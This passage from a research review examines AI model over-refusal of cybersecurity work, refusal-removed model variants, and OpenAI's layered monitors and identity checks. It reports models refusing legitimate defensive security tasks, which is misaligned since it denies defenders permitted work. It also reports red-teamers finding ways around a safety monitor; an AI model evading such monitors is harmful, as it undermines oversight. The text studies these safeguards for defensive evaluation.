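Telling the models that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the mention from the first group, refusals fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the keyword comparison because the tasks stayed the same. One plausible explanation is that attackers often claim to have permission, so the models learned to associate the claim with harmful requests. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a keyword and a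 claim of permission, seems to come from only about ten requests.

The overall refusal rate may be too high, because Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. All three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The finding about permission matters most for coding agents. Their standing instructions often state their role and authority, and there may be no human available to rephrase a declined request.

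### Whether defenders get better answers without refusals

If refusals get in the way of defensive work, a model without them might be more useful. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, tested this in July 2026 with one model from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, each alongside a publicly released version whose refusals someone had removed. They separated answering from answering well:

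U = C × Q

U is the usefulness of an answer. C is 1 if the model gives a usable answer and 0 otherwise, and Q is the quality of the usable answer.

C made little difference to diagnosis, in which the models had to decide whether code contained a flaw, name the type of flaw and identify the faulty line. Both Gemma versions gave usable answers about 97% of the time. The modified Qwen version gave usable answers slightly less often than the original on every task.

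The original Gemma detected flaws slightly more accurately than the modified version (58.4% against 57.2%), while the modified Qwen was slightly more accurate than its original (56.8% against 55.7%). Both modified versions were better at finding the faulty line. Gemma's first guess was right 10.1% of the time, up from 9.0%, and Qwen's was right 6.95% of the time, up from 4.1%. With 2,100 answers per version, Gemma's gain could easily be due to chance, but Qwen's is less likely to be.

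The results for code repair were very different. Li and colleagues asked the two Gemma versions to fix 59 flaws in Java programs, describing each repair in three ways, for 177 tasks in all.

| Stage reached | Original Gemma | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answer | 53 | 120 |
| Patch fits the program | 44 | 115 |
| Patched program compiles | 16 | 58 |
| Known attack no longer works | 3 | 12 |
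| Passes every test | 2 | 6 |

The modified version produced three times as many complete repairs, mainly because it answered more often. Of its usable answers, 5.0% passed every test, compared with 3.8% for the original, but with so few successes that difference is too small to be meaningful. Its answers compiled more often (48% against 30%), so their quality may also have improved. Malformed patches also counted as unusable, so not every missing answer was a refusal.

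The wording of the request explains much of the gap. The original model gave 32 usable answers when the request used neutral language, 13 when it mentioned authorisation and 8 when it used professional security terms. Both of its complete repairs came from neutral requests, for which the modified version produced only one. Campbell and colleagues found a similar drop in older models when requests mentioned authorisation.

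When Li and colleagues tried neutral requests in other languages, the modified version lost its advantage. In Python, the original completed 6 of 71 repairs and the modified version completed 5. In C and C++, the original completed 7 of 65 and the modified version 4. Adding the neutral Java requests brings the totals to 15 for the original and 10 for the modified version. Removing refusals made the model more likely to help with security work when the request used security language, but there is no good evidence that it made the repairs more accurate.

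*Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), a later study of coding agents, reached a similar conclusion. It compared original models with versions whose publishers say they removed the refusals. The agents had to demonstrate known software flaws in a closed test environment, as an authorised security tester might.

| Model family and benchmark | Tasks | Solved by original | Solved by modified version |
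|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| GLM, CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM, CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for four comparisons, and it would not have been significant if a single task had turned out differently. It also reversed when outside providers ran GLM models on the same 120 tasks with different software. The original solved 69 and the modified version 56.

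Refusals may have played little part in these results. Zabihi and Pelaseyed used a language model to check excerpts from 650 runs of the original models for refusals, and it found none. The excerpts left out much of the text, so it could have missed some. The researchers also did not confirm that the modified versions refuse less, or that this is the only way they differ from the originals. Still, a defender who switches to a model advertised as having no refusals cannot count on better results.

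### Permissive models, monitors and verified users

A company that hosts its own model can allow more security work and use other defences against attackers. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It sorted security requests into three groups and trained the model to treat them differently:

- Low-risk dual-use requests have legitimate or educational purposes but could help an attacker. The model answers them fully.
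- High-risk dual-use requests involve advanced work such as complex exploitation or scanning on a large scale. The model helps as far as it can without giving the riskiest details.
- Harmful actions include working malware and the theft of passwords or data from other people's systems. The model refuses or steers the user towards something safer.

Outside the model, two automatic monitors check conversations. A fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then assigns that content to one of the groups. OpenAI can block an answer, send risky traffic to a less capable model, or warn, restrict or ban an account. It also tracks each account over time, because a pattern of requests often reveals more about a user than a single request does.

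The third layer is identity verification. All logged-in users start with access to the model's advanced security abilities, but those who often use the high-risk functions must verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber. This programme covers work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and taking malware apart to see how it works. Verified users are still monitored and can lose access if they keep asking for harmful actions. A verified identity is harder to fake than a claim of permission in a prompt, although OpenAI accepts that some bad actors may get through.

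### What the monitor misses and what it wrongly flags

Two measures describe the monitor's accuracy. Recall is the share of risky content that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged content that really is risky. OpenAI published these figures for the reasoning monitor:

| Content checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

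About 63 of every 100 prompts that the monitor flagged were not in the high-risk or harmful groups, and the same was true of about 76 of every 100 flagged answers. OpenAI accepted false alarms to catch more of the dangerous content. For a legitimate user, a false alarm could mean a blocked answer, a weaker model or a request to prove their identity. False alarms can also help attackers, because reviewers who have to sort through many of them may take longer to find a real threat.

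These figures come from a deliberately difficult test made up of borderline cases and content that an earlier monitor had missed, so they do not give the precision in everyday use. That depends on how common risky content is:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of content that is risky, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless content that the monitor wrongly flags. Suppose 1% of security conversations are risky and recall is 88.8%. Because risky conversations are so rare, a monitor that wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones has a precision of about 31%, so most of its flags are false alarms. If it wrongly flags only 0.5%, precision rises to about 64%.

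The monitor also misses some risky answers. The fast classifier has a recall of at least 90%, and the reasoning monitor receives only what the classifier passes on. If their errors were independent, the two together would catch about 80% of risky answers as difficult as those in the test (0.90 × 0.888). In 2,151 hours of adversarial testing, specialists confirmed 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked. Other testers spent 1,375 hours looking for general ways around it and found six that worked on all the sample requests. The AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed more work, but released the model because the other layers would still apply to anyone who got past it.

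### Can cyber refusals be relaxed on their own?

The layered approach assumes that a developer can make a model more permissive about security and leave its other refusals in place. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex was more helpful than GPT-5.2-thinking with legitimate security work and about as safe on other subjects, which is consistent with this assumption. But GPT-5.3-Codex was only mildly more permissive and still refused to write malware, and the two models differed in many other ways.

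OpenAI's later GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which are meant to be more permissive with security work, would make a better test. Researchers could send the same requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm to a permissive model and its ordinary counterpart, with all outside monitors switched off. Safety scores for the whole product would not be enough, because a monitor might be blocking answers that the model itself would have given.

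Anthropic divides access between two related models, Mythos and Fable 5, a version of Mythos that the public can use. Fable 5's release in June 2026 showed that over-refusal had not ended with the models of 2024. Li and colleagues report that stronger safeguards around risky subjects led to broad refusals of harmless security work, including reading security materials and writing defensive code. Like OpenAI, Anthropic gives different users different levels of access. This split is evidence about whether training can loosen one kind of refusal and keep the rest only if the models themselves learned to refuse different things, and not if the difference lies in filters around them.

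Hadetskyi and colleagues found that removing cybersecurity refusals from open-weight models often weakened refusals of other harms too, which gives some reason for caution. But they studied changes to finished models, and a developer can also continue training the model on examples of the refusals it should keep, which those changes did not include. PurpCode's second stage shows that training on several aims at once can correct a side effect of earlier training, at least for over-refusal.

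### Protections that stay behind

The developer of an open-weight model cannot make it permissive and rely on Trusted Access to keep attackers out, because monitors and identity checks are not part of the downloaded weights. The developer also has to choose one level of permissiveness for everyone. A hosted service can check a defender's identity and adjust the model's limits accordingly, but a downloaded model can distinguish users only by the text of their requests, and an attacker can type the same claim of permission as a defender.
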